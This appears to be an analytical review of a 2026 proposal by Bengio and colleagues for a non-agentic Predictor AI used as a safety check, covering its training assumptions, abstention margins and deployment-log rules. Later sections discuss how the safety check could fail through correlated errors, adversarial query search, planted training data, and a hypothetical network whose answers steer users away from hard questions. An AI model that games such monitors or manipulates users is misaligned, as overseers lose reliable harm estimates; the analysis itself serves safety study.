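Most of the Predictor's training records state only that someone made a claim, for example that a newspaper reported a bridge closure. The claim itself, that the bridge closed, is a latent statement, meaning that the data don't directly record whether it is true. A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that may help answer a query, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. When a query involves a reported claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among these statements. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether claims are true, even on subjects where the data contain only what people said.

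The Explainer also helps when the network is in use. In the sprinkler example, suppose someone sees wet grass and asks about the sprinkler. The Explainer might propose "it rained", which splits the question into easier parts:

0.70 · 0.21 + 0.30 · 0.69 = 0.35

The 0.70 and 0.30 are the probabilities of rain and no rain given wet grass. The 0.21 and 0.69 are the probabilities that the sprinkler was on in each case. With many latent statements, the system averages over sampled truth values instead of adding up every combination.

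This extends training to questions that don't appear in the original text. But each part of the calculation is a query, so the total is only as accurate as the Predictor's answers to the parts. The Explainer is also a learned network, and if it never proposes an important cause, the Predictor may not be trained on questions about that cause.

### Questions about the effects of predictions

Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose the Predictor gives a bank a 90 percent chance of failing. Someone who observes this forecast can treat it as evidence that the bank was already weak. If an experimenter instead sets the forecast to 90 percent regardless of the evidence, it is not evidence about the bank's past, but it may still make customers withdraw their money. Requirement 3.28 is that the Predictor must learn to answer questions about what happens when a forecast is set this way,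 which are called interventional queries.

Bengio and colleagues suggest generating training questions from small causal graphs sampled during training. For example, a graph might link a forecast to withdrawals and withdrawals to bank failure. The designer could set the forecast to various values and ask about failure each time. They also suggest building toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. The network can learn the form of an intervention from these questions, but the sampled graphs still have to include the effects that matter in real use.

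If publishing a forecast q made the bank's probability of failure 0.1 + 0.5q, only a forecast of 0.2 would be consistent with its own effect. Other situations have several consistent forecasts, and the surrounding software must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) studies this choice, which arises after training and doesn't change the Predictor's target.

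### What Assumption 4.13 assumes

The case for accuracy in use depends on Assumption 4.13. Write λ_n for the deployment query distribution and Q_t for the Predictor after t training steps. The assumption is that some sequence of error limits δ_t shrinks to zero while

λ_n( |Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t ) → 0

In other words, as training continues, the chance that a user's query gets an answer noticeably different from the posterior falls to zero.

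Proposition 4.14 is that the probability under λ_n of a failure of epistemic caution falls to zero. Epistemic caution means avoiding confidence that the posterior doesn't support. For a chosen ρ, a failure is a query where the Predictor's answer is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or where its answer is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ. With ρ = 0.1, answering 0.03 when the posterior is 0.2 would be a failure.

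The proof starts from the fact that every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2, or 0.05 in this example. Once δ_t is below 0.05, every failure belongs to the set of queries whose probability is assumed to shrink to zero. The proof is valid, but it assumes the difficult part, that training on queries from π leads to good answers on queries from λ_n.

The assumption has some support in the limit, because the cap on query length makes the set of queries finite. If π covered all of them and training drove the average loss to zero, every answer would converge to the posterior. But training may not reach the loss's unique minimum, and even a very low average loss gives no useful guarantee when some queries are vastly more common in deployment than in training. The earlier hardness results also suggest that, for some queries, no network of manageable size could give accurate answers, however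 long it trained.

Proposition 4.16 concerns statements whose truth can be deduced from the data. Its proof assumes that the Predictor's answer converges on each query separately. This premise is stronger than Assumption 4.13, which allows errors to persist on queries that users never ask.

Bengio and colleagues concede in Remark 4.15 that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments test unfamiliar conditions. If each query had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, ten million queries would produce about ten failures. An attacker who searched for failures could cause many more. The assumption keeps λ_n fixed as training continues, but an attacker would choose new queries for each version of the network. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries outside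 the scope of their argument.

### Language, margins and abstention

Bengio and colleagues' main reply to the problem of coverage is that language is compositional. People understand new sentences because they know the words and how to combine them, and existing language models show a similar ability. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that a network can therefore generalize to properties of the world not seen in training. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a network to report what it has learned.) Ko and Domke's results are modest evidence for this kind of generalization, since their networks handled new pairings of familiar priors and likelihoods with a moderate loss of accuracy.

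When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of latent statements would drift. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "most experts say X". The two would have the same answer for most training questions, so the loss could stay low, but the network would be wrong whenever the experts were. The 2026 paper assumes adequate understanding of language and proposes testing it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests would help, but they too can include only a small sample of statements.

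Another audience member objected that someone could plant false statements in the training data. Bengio replied that the system would record them as claims from a particular source rather than as facts. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out attacks on the data-labeling process or attacks that systematically change the training distribution.

Appendix C.2 addresses the objection that exact inference is intractable and data are finite. The accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation, as is standard in learning theory. With finite data and computation, Bengio and colleagues recommend using conservative margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. If the highest acceptable probability of harm is 0.01 and the Predictor's error is at most 0.004, the software should release an answer only when the estimated probability of harm is below 0.006.

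This works if someone knows the size of the error on that particular query. The average error on common queries could be far smaller than the error on a rare one. The software also uses the Predictor's own estimates to determine when to abstain, so a confident but wrong estimate of low harm wouldn't cause it to abstain. Comparing the Predictor's direct answer with the Explainer's average might reveal some of these errors but, like the earlier check for contradictory answers, it would miss a mistake that affected both. Bengio and colleagues list a separate estimator of the error in the harm estimates as future work.

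The main safety result in the 2026 paper concerns harms that need many coordinated errors. It excludes isolated honest mistakes and doesn't require every answer to be right. In one example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the safety check wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since their theorem doesn't assume independence.

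Poor coverage is one way independence could fail. Suppose training included almost no questions about gradual psychological influence, and the Predictor learned to treat it as harmless. That one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, even if the Predictor had no hidden goal. If one trained network in a hundred made the mistake, the relevant probability would be close to 0.01. It could be higher if every training run used the same incomplete set of questions.

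### Using deployment logs

A designer could try to make Assumption 4.13 more plausible by matching π to logged queries. But Requirement 3.36 bars any training signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, so that training doesn't favour a network that steers events. The requirements don't mention query logs, so whether they allow this matching is open to interpretation.

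On the most natural reading, a designer may use a log that is complete before training starts. Weights that depend only on the query don't change the correct answers, and every candidate network gets the same questions. Bengio and colleagues also allow later observations to enter the dataset as ordinary records for a new training run. The log partly reflects earlier answers, since users may ask more about topics on which the last version alarmed them. The next version would then train more on those topics but get no reward for being alarming.

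Updating the mixture continuously from live use is much harder to reconcile with the requirement. A network whose answers discouraged difficult questions would get an easier mixture and could reach a lower average loss. A designer who kept whichever version had the lowest loss on its own users' queries would be selecting networks partly for their effect on users. Choosing the version that people returned to most often would clearly violate the requirement.

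Under Requirement 5.17, the distribution π must also give equal probability to queries that differ only by swapping future outcomes that the prior treats alike. Suppose users ask about heads nine times as often as tails for a future toss of a fair coin, and nothing else depends on the toss. Copying those proportions into π would break this rule, even though the imbalance seems harmless. The designer could give both questions the same weight, but π would then match actual use less closely. The rule leaves more freedom for questions about the past, because the swaps don't change past events.
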